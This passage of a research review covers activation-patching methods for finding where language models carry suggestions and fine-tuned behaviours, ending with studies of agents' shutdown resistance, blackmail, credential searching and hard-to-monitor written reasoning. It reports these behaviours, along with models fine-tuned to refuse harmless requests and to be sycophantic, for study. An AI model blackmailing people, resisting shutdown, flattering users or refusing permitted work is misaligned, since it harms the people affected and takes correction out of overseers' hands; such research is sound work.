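A random token has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, and full stops and commas are there no more often than that. They are in the list because they are common. The evidence for indents and blank lines is strong for Gemma, but this table contains almost no evidence for singling out punctuation for DeepSeek. "Wrong" and "author" also occur in the suggestion itself, and probably in many responses, so their high shares aren't evidence for the question in particular.

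The activations at a line break could plausibly encode an opinion stated earlier in the prompt. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from the activations at a token. Punctuation and words like "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models summarise the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it, and that the comma is sometimes as important to the result as the phrase.

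Im and colleagues compare their finding with work on models that reason over meaningless filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recovered intermediate results from the activations at dots and counting sequences with 82 to 94% accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that inserting irrelevant tokens improved performance, and that the gain depended on the token and the model. The comparison is loose because the filler in those experiments gave the model extra positions in which to work on a problem, while an indent in an ordinary response might only store what the model has already worked out.

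### Edits that the model may never make

The module can produce the right predictions through a mechanism that the model doesn't use. When its task is to add the suggestion's effect, it edits a run in which the suggestion never appears. It must have learned from the training stories what that one sentence usually does, and it can write this effect wherever later layers will use it. A strong edit at an indent shows that the indent is a good place to intervene, but the model itself may store the suggestion elsewhere.

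In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a trained intervention can connect unrelated parts of a model. Their thought experiment resembles the small network Makelov and colleagues built, but it links an unused record of the subject's gender to a direction the model normally uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. Patching the two together can turn "is" into "are" when "woman" replaces "man", although the model has no such rule. Sutter and colleagues found such false connections in trained interventions on subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. They restricted those interventions to linear maps, whereas Im and colleagues' module is more flexible.

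*Whose Effect Is It?* found that trained directions often had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same place. Some had an effect even where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess came from training objectives that reward larger effects, and it mostly disappeared when the objective was to match the real input's effect. Im and colleagues' objective is the safer kind because overshooting the target increases the divergence. However, a direction can match the target without working through the same mechanism as the real input.

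### The test with ordinary patching

For this reason, Im and colleagues treated the module's results as hypotheses and tested them by patching the model's own activations from one run into the other. They patched the question, the filler tokens, or both. The filler tokens were line breaks and indents for Gemma, and line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek.

Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% of the divergence in Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. These effects were about 2.3 to 8.1 times those of patching the same number of random tokens, so the places the module identified matter in the unedited model.

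Im and colleagues say that these tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the divergence remained. Some of the rest may pass through other words in the response, and some may go straight from the suggestion to later layers. Patching the question and the whole response together would show how much of the divergence can be recovered at these positions. If that recovered only 30%, the 16.2% already recovered would be more than half of the recoverable amount.

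The result for filler tokens has another weakness, because the score includes predictions made at the patched positions. A model can continue in many ways after a line break, so the two prompts' predictions may differ more there than in the middle of a phrase. Suppose line breaks and indents account for 30% of the total divergence, and patching them removes a third of that share. Recovery would be 10% even if no later predictions changed. Random tokens don't control for this, because most of them have less divergence to remove. Leaving the patched positions out of the score would solve the problem. DeepSeek's 11.3% from patching the question is better evidence that a patch influenced the response from a distance, because the question is in the prompt, which the score doesn't cover.

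Individual examples do suggest that filler tokens affect later words. In one story, the author complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. A single edit at an indent, intended to remove the suggestion's effect, made Gemma more likely to write that the attendants had treated the author "unfairly" and less likely to write that the author felt "dismissed". But the module made this edit, so the same doubts about its route apply. Patching the question and filler tokens with real activations also changed the framing in some stories. With the suggestion's influence reduced, Gemma was more likely to describe an author's reaction to an apology as "guilt" and less likely to call the author "suspicious".

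### Changes of style

In DeepSeek's version of the flight story, patching lowered the probability of "Hmm" by as much as 23.7 percentage points and raised that of "Okay" by as much as 25.6. It also moved about 15 points from "B" to "A", presumably the letters for the two verdicts. The letters matter much more to the user, but an average divergence does not give them more weight.

Much of the divergence may come from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text says. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) rescored 400 responses to mathematics problems under two extra prompts, one praising the solution as correct and brilliant and the other condemning it as wrong and incoherent. Of the tokens that both prompts affected noticeably, 91.4 to 95.8% moved in the same direction. The large changes were mostly in words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while numbers and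 operators hardly moved.

Some agreement is expected, because replacing the prompt that produced a response with any other prompt tends to make the response's words less probable. But He and colleagues also looked at all the tokens the model could have written. Of those that the praise affected noticeably, 77 to 79% moved noticeably in the same direction under the criticism, and 13 to 15% moved noticeably in the opposite direction.

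Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, found a similar pattern when they put a reference solution in the prompt. The average change in log-probability was 0.263 for style words and 0.083 for mathematical content. They then scored the same response with an incorrect solution in the prompt and subtracted that change from the first. This subtraction largely cancels the effect that any reference solution has on style, and the tokens with the largest remaining changes were more often mathematical.

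The same idea would improve the test on moral dilemmas. A researcher could compare "I think the author is in the wrong" with "I think the author is in the right" rather than with a prompt that has no suggestion. "Hmm" would no longer contribute to the divergence if both opinions make it less likely by the same amount, but "unfairly" would still contribute if one opinion makes it less likely and the other makes it more likely. The prompts would also align token for token if "wrong" and "right" are single tokens. Patching every position in one layer would then recover exactly 100%, which gives a reference for smaller patches.

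### Paths that the fixed response leaves out

A suggestion can influence an answer directly, or by changing the reasoning the model writes first. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two using multiple-choice questions and hints such as a professor's opinion. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. In both cases they recorded the change in the probability of the hinted answer.

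They selected reasoning that a judge model classified as not mentioning the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant in all three of their main models on all three datasets. On two datasets it was larger than the direct effect in Llama-3-8B, and on two it was smaller in Gemma-3-4B. The judge missed many mentions in a manual check, so some of the selected reasoning may have referred to the hint.

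Im and colleagues' comparison measures only the direct effect on each prediction. They include responses written with the suggestion but feed the same text to both runs, so any influence already in the text cancels. For example, the suggestion might raise the chance of the sentence "The author was looking for a fight" from 10% to 30%. If the fixed response continues differently, the comparison measures the change where that sentence would have started, but not the harsher reasoning that would have followed. And if the fixed response concludes that the author was clearly in the wrong, both runs will probably predict the same verdict, even if the suggestion led the model to that conclusion.

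The patching results therefore don't show how much of the fall in accuracy passes through the question and filler tokens. To find out, a researcher could patch the question, let the model write new responses and count the verdicts.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show how small changes in wording can add up. They gave a model a prompt containing a professor's hint and took reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint, had the model finish it 100 times, and repeated this with progressively more sentences. Over 40 questions, the share of answers that followed the hint usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

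The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. "Wait" often introduces a second thought, so a model that writes it less may be less likely to reconsider a wrong answer. A control that removes changes common to all suggestions could therefore also remove part of the mechanism.

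## Fine-tuned behaviour, studied with one prompt and two models

Refusal pairs change the prompt, and steered runs add a vector to one model. A researcher can also run the same prompt through two models, one fine-tuned to show a behaviour and one without that training. The fine-tuned model provides the clean run, and the original model provides the corrupted one. Both runs use the same tokens, so every position lines up and the only differences come from the fine-tuning.

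Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, called this cross-model activation patching. They told Llama-7B which objects were in which boxes, then asked what one box contained. The model was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. Llama-7B matched their accuracy when it was given the fine-tuned models' outputs from the heads that fetch the object's name. The patch could easily have failed, since fine-tuning might have changed how the models encode information.

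Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to long answers. Before each new token, they ran a safety-trained model on the text so far and copied the activations of selected neurons into a version without the safety training, which then generated the token. Another model scored the finished answer for safety. They report that patching 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, based on raw scores. On the normalised scale, the patch closed 81 to 102% of the gap between the two versions on one set of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

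Both experiments patched the position where the model was producing its next token, so they don't show whether training changed how the model reads a request or how it writes the answer.

### Patching only what the model has already read

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated reading from writing by patching only the KV cache, which holds the keys and values from every attention layer for each token the model has processed. When the model produces a later token, an attention head compares that token's query with the stored keys to set how much attention each earlier token gets, then copies a weighted average of the stored values. In a standard transformer, activations at earlier positions can influence later ones only through these keys and values.

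Suppose a model has been fine-tuned to answer English questions in German. The researcher copies its cache for the question into the original model, which then generates the answer with its own weights. If the answer is in German, the fine-tuned model's processing of the question was enough to produce the behaviour. If it is in English, the behaviour also needs the fine-tuned weights while the answer is being generated.

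Loos and Eberle replaced three different amounts of the cache:

- **All but the last prompt token.** The receiving model processes the last prompt token itself, then writes the answer.
- **The whole prompt.** Both models process the last prompt token. The receiving model chooses the first token of the answer, but the cache keeps the other model's keys and values for the last prompt token.
- **Every token.** The same happens throughout the answer. The receiving model chooses each token, and the other model supplies the keys and values that later tokens will read.

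They patched the fine-tuned model's cached activations into the original model, which is denoising, and the original model's cached activations into the fine-tuned model, which is noising.

Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Most of Qwen3.5's attention layers compress the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of storing separate keys and values for each token, so the researchers copied the state in those layers.

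The researchers trained each model on twelve tasks, one at a time. Four were conventions: replying in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and writing out reasoning when told to give only a number. Four were dispositions: sycophancy about geography, and misalignment learned from bad medical advice, from risky financial advice, and from advice on extreme sports. The last four were skills: turning shipping entries into structured records, parsing sentences into trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

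### Counting behaviour and comparing predictions

The main score was the rate of the behaviour in sampled text. Loos and Eberle used 43 to 150 test prompts per task and sampled 20 completions of each, so every rate comes from 860 to 3,000 completions. Programs labelled most of them, and the one for German looked for common German words and word forms. A judge model labelled the completions for misalignment and sycophancy.

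This score doesn't require a pair of answer tokens or a known position, and unlike teacher forcing, it includes the effects of the model's own earlier words. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped layers between a base model and a preference-tuned one, and used the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a rejected one as its score. That score takes less compute, but researchers have to choose both responses in advance.

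Rates are less precise than one would expect from the number of completions, especially for rare behaviours. If two of 43 questions always produced a misaligned answer and the others never did, the rate would be 4.7%, and leaving out one of those two questions would roughly halve it. Loos and Eberle allow for this by resampling whole prompts when they compute confidence intervals.

Sampling thousands of completions for every possible patch would be slow. To find which tokens mattered, they used teacher forcing on a response from the model that supplied the cache, extended the patch one token at a time, and compared the patched predictions with those of both models:

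closeness = distance from original / (distance from original + distance from fine-tuned)

The distances are average KL divergences. A score of 0 means the predictions match the original model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. If the patched predictions are 0.3 from the original and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. But distances of 3 and 1 also give 0.75, although those predictions are far from both models. A patch that only damaged the model could therefore score 0.5, as if it had transferred half of the behaviour.

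Loos and Eberle caution that this score may not match what the model would write. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, found a clear mismatch between a similar measure and accuracy. They gave an updated DeepSeek model its predecessor's cache and asked it to look up values in a list. As the list grew from 512 to about 32,000 tokens, the divergence between the model's predictions with the old cache and with its own rose from 2.9 to 30.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet at the greatest length, the model was more accurate with the old cache (31%) than with its own (26%).

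Their results also show how much a first-token score can miss. On one question-answering test, the two caches led to the same first token in 87.5% of cases, but 46.2% of all answers differed later.

### Which behaviours travel with the cache

Most behaviours either moved with the cache in both directions or in neither:

| Behaviour | Does the fine-tuned cache produce it in the original model? | Does the fine-tuned model lose it with the original cache? |
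|---|---|---|
| German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Written reasoning, Qwen models | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning, Llama | Yes | No |
| Structured records, parsing, phonetic symbols | Mostly no | Mostly no |

Patching more of the cache generally had an equal or larger effect. Some effects were only partial. With the fine-tuned cache, the original Qwen2.5 wrote in lowercase about 48% of the time. The Llama result for written reasoning looks like an either-or circuit, in which the cache or the weights alone are enough, but the original Llama already wrote out its reasoning fairly often, so this is a poor test of that.

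Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can produce misalignment, a behaviour with no characteristic wording. After this training, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of open-ended questions on other subjects, while the original model gave none. Patching the fine-tuned model's cache into the original at every token raised the original's rate to 4.8%, two thirds of the fine-tuned rate. When the patch left out the last prompt token, the cache alone was not enough to produce misalignment in the Qwen models, although the fine-tuned models still relied on it.

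Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning works like a steering vector that training writes into the prompt's representations, activating something the original model can already do. All the conventions fit this account, because the original models could follow them nearly as well when prompted to. The parsing task, by contrast, uses 117 intent names and 77 other labels that appear only in the training data.

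The comparison therefore mixes two differences. The conventions differ from the skills both in kind and in whether the original model could already perform them on request. A fairer test would include a skill that the original model has but doesn't normally use.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the cache may hold information that the receiving model can't use. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) patched factual knowledge between pretrained models and their post-trained versions. Activations from the pretrained model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which the paper attributes to new representations developed in post-training. The noising results help resolve this ambiguity for skills. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their skills when given the original model's cache for the prompt, so those skills didn't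 depend on a change in how the prompt was processed.

Replacing the cache at every token reduced performance on parsing and structured records. But in parsing, 17 to 41% of the answers collapsed into repetition, so part of that drop comes from damage to the model.

Skills can still transfer through other activations. The heads that Prakash and colleagues patched act at the last token, where the model produces its answer. In KV-cache patching, the receiving model still does that computation itself. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) likewise recovered 91 to 94% of a fine-tuned model's performance by patching 16 directions at one layer.

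Some evidence suggests that the cache also transfers conventions in much larger models. Tao and colleagues tested the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on the same look-up task. It scored 0% with its own cache, typically restating the question, but 91% with the post-trained model's cache for a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The prompt included both the list and an instruction to return only the value, so the cache probably carried the post-trained model's response to that instruction, though better encoding of the list could also explain the gain.

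### A few tokens in the chat template

When Loos and Eberle extended the patch token by token in Qwen2.5, closeness rose in jumps. For several behaviours, including German and lowercase, much of the rise came in the system prompt, at chat-template markers and at the model's name. The user's message usually added little. Closeness jumped again at the template tokens after the message, especially at the last token of the prompt. This jump was moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions.

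The Qwen3.5 tests used no system prompt, and almost the whole effect on conventions and dispositions came from the last few template tokens. Replacing everything up to the end of the user's message with the fine-tuned model's cache moved the original model's predictions only to between 0.02 and 0.17.

These tokens were the same in every training example, so training could store a general instruction there, such as "answer in German", whatever the request. The early refusal experiment on Llama-2 also showed a strong effect at the template marker that closes the user's turn. Loos and Eberle warn that finding the same positions in different studies doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

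The jumps also depend on the order of patching. By the time the patch reaches the last prompt token, every earlier token has its fine-tuned keys and values. The last token also attends to the whole prompt, so its activations may summarise a signal that other tokens carry too. Patching it alone would show whether those activations are enough to produce the jump. The token's position also doesn't identify the weights that training changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction, describing activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect while the model runs.

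Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, show that which tokens matter depends on the training. They fine-tuned models to show a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under different system prompts. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the original model's and measured how much the rate of the behaviour changed. Patching the system-prompt tokens removed much of the behaviour when it appeared only under its training prompt. When the behaviour had spread to other prompts, the template tokens that introduce the answer mattered more.

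Loos and Eberle also credit *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), which had restored alignment in misaligned models by replacing the cache for everything before the user's message. They added the reverse direction, answer-token patching, and the comparison with skills.

### Stronger training changes the answer

Whether a fine-tuned model relies on its cache depends on how strongly it was trained. Loos and Eberle tested this mainly with German replies in Qwen2.5, varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. They gave the fine-tuned model the original cache for all but the last prompt token. At their usual learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the German replies disappeared. At 10⁻⁴, the model still replied in German 64% of the time, and at twice that rate, it did so 86% of the time.

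The fine-tuned cache made the original model produce German 78 to 97% of the time at all these learning rates. So stronger training left the signal in the cache but added a second way to produce the behaviour.

Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter had a similar effect at lower learning rates. When given the original model's cache, a fully fine-tuned model replied in German about 60% of the time at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 97% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, the original model replied in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache, so the behaviour came mostly from the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing. A researcher using the same patch would reach opposite conclusions about where the behaviour arises, depending on how the model was trained.

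In fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models, replacing the prompt's cache still cut misalignment from 5–8% to at most 2%. But sycophancy persisted in 45–80% of answers, compared with 9–24% after LoRA training.

### What the second model must lack

All twelve tasks are narrow, which may partly explain why a few constant tokens matter so much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on unrelated web text. The average activation difference at the first few tokens often revealed the subject of the training, and adding it to a model's activations produced text like the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of this trace. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

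Loos and Eberle trained their models to refuse harmless requests whatever the subject, so a constant signal in the template is enough to produce a refusal. A production model has to refuse some requests and answer others, so it needs information from the user's message. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment in which chat models with ordinary safety training received their base models' caches, and most of them became more harmful. This suggests that ordinary safety training also depends on the cache, but not that it uses the same few tokens.

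The method also needs a comparison model that lacks the behaviour but is otherwise similar. For a production model, the only earlier version available may be the pretrained one, which also differs in how it follows instructions, formats answers and ends them. The tokens would still match, but the two runs would differ in many features, as runs on a badly chosen pair of prompts do.

Sometimes the earlier model already has the behaviour, as the base models did in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests of sycophancy. Patching between the two models can then show how later training changed the behaviour, but it largely misses whatever produces it in both.

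## Blackmail, sabotage and other conduct of long-running agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Even two runs from the same prompt diverge, because the model samples its words at random and the tools return different text once the commands differ. If two runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, the probability that they still match is about 67% after 20 steps and about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰) after 200.

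Agents break the other four assumptions too. Removing a threat from a scenario may also change whether the model suspects a test, so the two prompts differ in more than one feature. An agent that blackmails someone may read an email, then notice that it contains a secret, and later form a plan, so no single position decides the outcome. No two tokens represent the alternatives, since an agent can resist shutdown by saving its work, finishing early or tampering with a file. And if the behaviour occurs in only some runs of the same prompt, the two prompts don't reliably produce different outcomes.

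A researcher could make the two runs line up again by giving the model the same transcript after two different prompts, as with the fixed responses to moral dilemmas. Because the transcript is fixed, patching would again miss any influence the prompt had by changing earlier steps.

Exact patching would also be very slow. A model with 60 layers of 64 heads has 3,840 heads, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens gives 384 million combinations of head and position. At one second per patch, testing them all would take about 12 years on one machine. Attribution patching needs only a few passes, but it still requires two aligned texts. For the most capable closed models, only the developer can read or replace activations.

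Five arXiv searches, covering tool calls, agent trajectories, blackmail, sabotage and steering, found no study that patches activations across a whole long run. Researchers have instead edited the scenario, resampled the written reasoning, or patched a single decision. The searches didn't include blogs or forums.

### Editing the scenario

A scenario edit tests a counterfactual by changing one circumstance in the prompt, running the agent many times and counting what it does. Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) varied whether an agent had a conflicting goal and whether it faced replacement. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the same two factors in a simpler setting, which Palisade Research introduced to study resistance to shutdown.

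In this setting, an agent works through maths problems, calling a command to get each one. With the third problem comes a notice that the next call will shut the machine down. If the agent makes that call, it can't submit its answers. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted how often its very next action was to make the call:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
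| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The first figure, 93%, counts every action by Gemini other than complying, including attempts to submit answers early or save results, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of those runs. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

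These edits identify a conflict in the prompt, between the task and the shutdown instruction, as a cause of the resistance. The last row is the most informative, because a strong drive to survive should cause resistance whether or not the work is finished. The threat of replacement is a weaker test because the researchers added it to instructions that already produced 100% compliance, and a modest preference for survival might not override such clear instructions. Adding the threat to the second version, where 16% of runs failed to comply, would make an effect easier to detect.

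The clarified instructions also changed two things at once. They gave shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep calling the command. The second change was made because the model had sometimes stopped without calling anything, believing this was how to accept shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the model knowing which action counts as compliance.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* supports the broader point about wording. Across more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, resistance depended on how strong and clear the shutdown instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, so its placement can matter too. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the environment, they worked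 less well than Google DeepMind's own prompts.

The "ambiguity" explanation is still disputed. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, one reader argued that the model may still recognise that shutdown would stop it achieving its goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about one unfinished task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both accounts fit every row of the table, but they make different predictions for situations where nobody has written an instruction against the particular unwanted action.

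Suspicion of a test further complicates the result. A judge model found doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% in the second. Without the rate for compliant runs, these figures don't show whether suspicion made resistance more likely.

### Resampling the reasoning behind blackmail

Editing a scenario shows which circumstances matter, but not how the model uses them. Macar and colleagues looked for causes in the written reasoning, using the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's experiments, in which an agent has found out about an employee's affair and can threaten to expose it. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

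Resampling a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each recurrence until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and used the number of attempts to measure the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes of continuations without the idea to those with the original sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

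Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival matters more than ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the continuations ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points. Removing sentences that stated plans had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, and that blackmail follows from the model noticing leverage and planning to use it.

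The evidence against sentences about survival as a cause of the blackmail is stronger than the evidence against self-preservation as a motive. The threat of replacement stays in the prompt, so it can still influence the model after every sentence about survival has been removed from its reasoning. A model can follow a cue that it never mentions, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with a professor's hint. To test whether the threat matters, a researcher would have to remove it from the scenario and let the model reason again from the start.

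The larger effect of plans is also partly a result of how the effect is measured. A continuation that never again contains anything like "send an email threatening to expose the affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail. Showing that the plan matters also doesn't explain why the model made it.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserting a sentence could prevent blackmail, for example one that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other reasoning had almost no effect on the outcome. The researchers then sampled from the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated blackmail. Yet the immediate effects were similar, with the plan changing soon after 62 to 65% of the copied or handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own. The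 model probably returned to its original plan more often after a sentence it would not have written.

A patch in a long run could fail in the same way, changing the next sentence but not the outcome.

Evidence from written reasoning also depends on the model writing down what influences it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

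### Patching a single decision

To study activations, researchers can cut the transcript just before one action. If the choice is between two actions and the next token reveals it, most of the standard method applies. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of requests in which one verb called for executing something and the other for analysing it. Copying the layer-24 residual stream at the last prompt position from the execution run into the analysis run made a tool call the most probable start of the reply on every held-out prompt. In earlier layers, the effect came from patching at the verb.

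A complete effect at the last position is unsurprising, as with the late-layer patches in the sycophancy experiments. The score also measures only whether the model would begin a tool call, not which command it would write.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might ask the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam when only one such draft exists. The agent must begin its reply with either "ACTION" or "ASK", so the researchers know where the choice appears and what the two options are. It was harder to find models that sometimes acted and sometimes asked. Only five of thirteen model families remained after the researchers excluded six that always asked or never asked and two that could not keep to the reply format.

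Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to tell runs in which the model was about to ask a needless question from runs in which it was about to act. They then changed the activation at the last prompt token only along the probe's direction, rather than copying a whole activation. This turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into valid actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most one of 74.

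This effect required pushing the activation well past its average in runs where the model acted, by as much as the whole gap between that average and the average when it asked. Setting the activation to the acting average changed only 12 to 20% of the questions in four of the models, and 75% in Phi-4. The direction gives control over the decision, but in most of the models it doesn't account for the ordinary difference between asking and acting. Similarly, the heads that generative causal mediation selected for verse needed enlarged vectors.

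A second probe detected whether the request was ambiguous. In the four models other than Phi-4, it was right even when the model asked needlessly, and changing the activation along this probe's direction didn't affect whether the model asked. Improving these models' ability to detect ambiguity would therefore probably not help. Zavattari and colleagues had begun with a different fault, in which agents repeated questions the user had already answered. That fault disappeared when the prompt included the agent's previous question, so its cause was in the prompt, and searching the activations for it would have been wasted effort.

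### Earlier steps and written reasoning

Those decisions involve little history. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task in which the agent must track changes over several steps. The agent must move unlocked log files to an archive and never touch locked ones. The first message lists which files are locked. Later messages say that a file's lock has changed but don't give its new state, so the agent has to work out whether the file is now locked.

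They made pairs of histories that differ only in the initial lock value of one file. They switched off written reasoning and copied activations from the history where the file is locked into the one where it is unlocked. The score was the log-probability of the command to move that file, normalised by the difference between the two runs. Copying activations from the rest of the history, excluding the lock value itself, closed up to 57% of the gap in Qwen3-8B and 39% in Qwen3.5-9B.

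They also replaced the command with a direct question about whether the file was locked. In the middle layers, most of the effect on the answer then came from the question's tokens. The model therefore seems to use different token positions when answering a question about the lock than when acting on it, even with the same history. A researcher who measured only patching's effect on the answer could look in the wrong place for the cause of the action.

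The score measures the probability of a single command. A locked file should lower that probability, but damage to the model could lower it too and be mistaken for an effect of the lock.

Patching can find activations that strongly influence an action even when the information they carry is out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi examined pairs in which the lock had changed since the opening message but the model still followed the old value, both in its answer and in its choice of command. In these pairs, the rest of the history accounted for 81% of the difference in the action in Qwen3-8B and 86% in Qwen3.5-9B.

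All of this patching used agents that acted without reasoning, and reasoning changed their behaviour greatly. In full episodes of up to eight turns, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file when it did not reason first, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% when it did.

To see what a reasoning agent relies on, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between the two histories in each pair. When the file was locked in the history but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs. When the file was unlocked in the history too, it moved the file in 45. The history hardly affected the choice once the reasoning was fixed, so patching the history at that point would probably have little effect on the action. The cause of the action is in the written reasoning, though the history presumably influenced that reasoning. This dependence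 isn't universal, since swapping the reasoning made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had changed after the opening message.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also found that changing an agent's reasoning text gave more control over its actions than editing its activations. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze to collect a key and reach a goal. Transplanting reasoning from another decision redirected the agent's next move, while the activation edits they tried during the reasoning had limited effects.

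They also cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose a direction immediately. The preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, typically 523 tokens before a choice appeared in the text, so patching only at the stated choice might be too late. But forcing a choice can understate the effect of later reasoning, as with the binary-digit problem. The maze agent also saw the whole map at every step but no record of its earlier moves, which made the run more like a series of separate puzzles than one long task.

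*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) comes closest to patching across a longer run. The study used 80 pairs of agent trajectories in Qwen3-32B. Each pair began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one dependency between calls, such as whether a later call used an earlier result. Patching shifted the information about this dependency that a decoder recovered from the activations at a later call, but it didn't shift any of the agent's actual next calls towards the other trajectory.

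### White-box evidence in system cards

Developers can study activations in their own models' transcripts, and they publish some of this work in system cards, the reports released with a model. Anthropic used attribution graphs and features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many components, most of them inactive at any moment.

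In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a transcript in which the agent searched for credentials. The researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code and resampled what the agent did next. When they weakened the feature, the agent pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the search. When they strengthened it moderately, the search also became less common, this time because the agent refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misaligned action more common, and strengthening the feature further made the agent refuse instead.

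Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its wrongness. Steering the feature changed what the agent did, which gives causal evidence about activations that a probe does not. However, the direction of the effect depends on the steering strength, so a test at one strength could have supported the opposite conclusion. Subtracting a feature can also push activations below any level seen in normal runs. Patching in the feature's value from a run where the agent worked normally would better show the feature's usual role.

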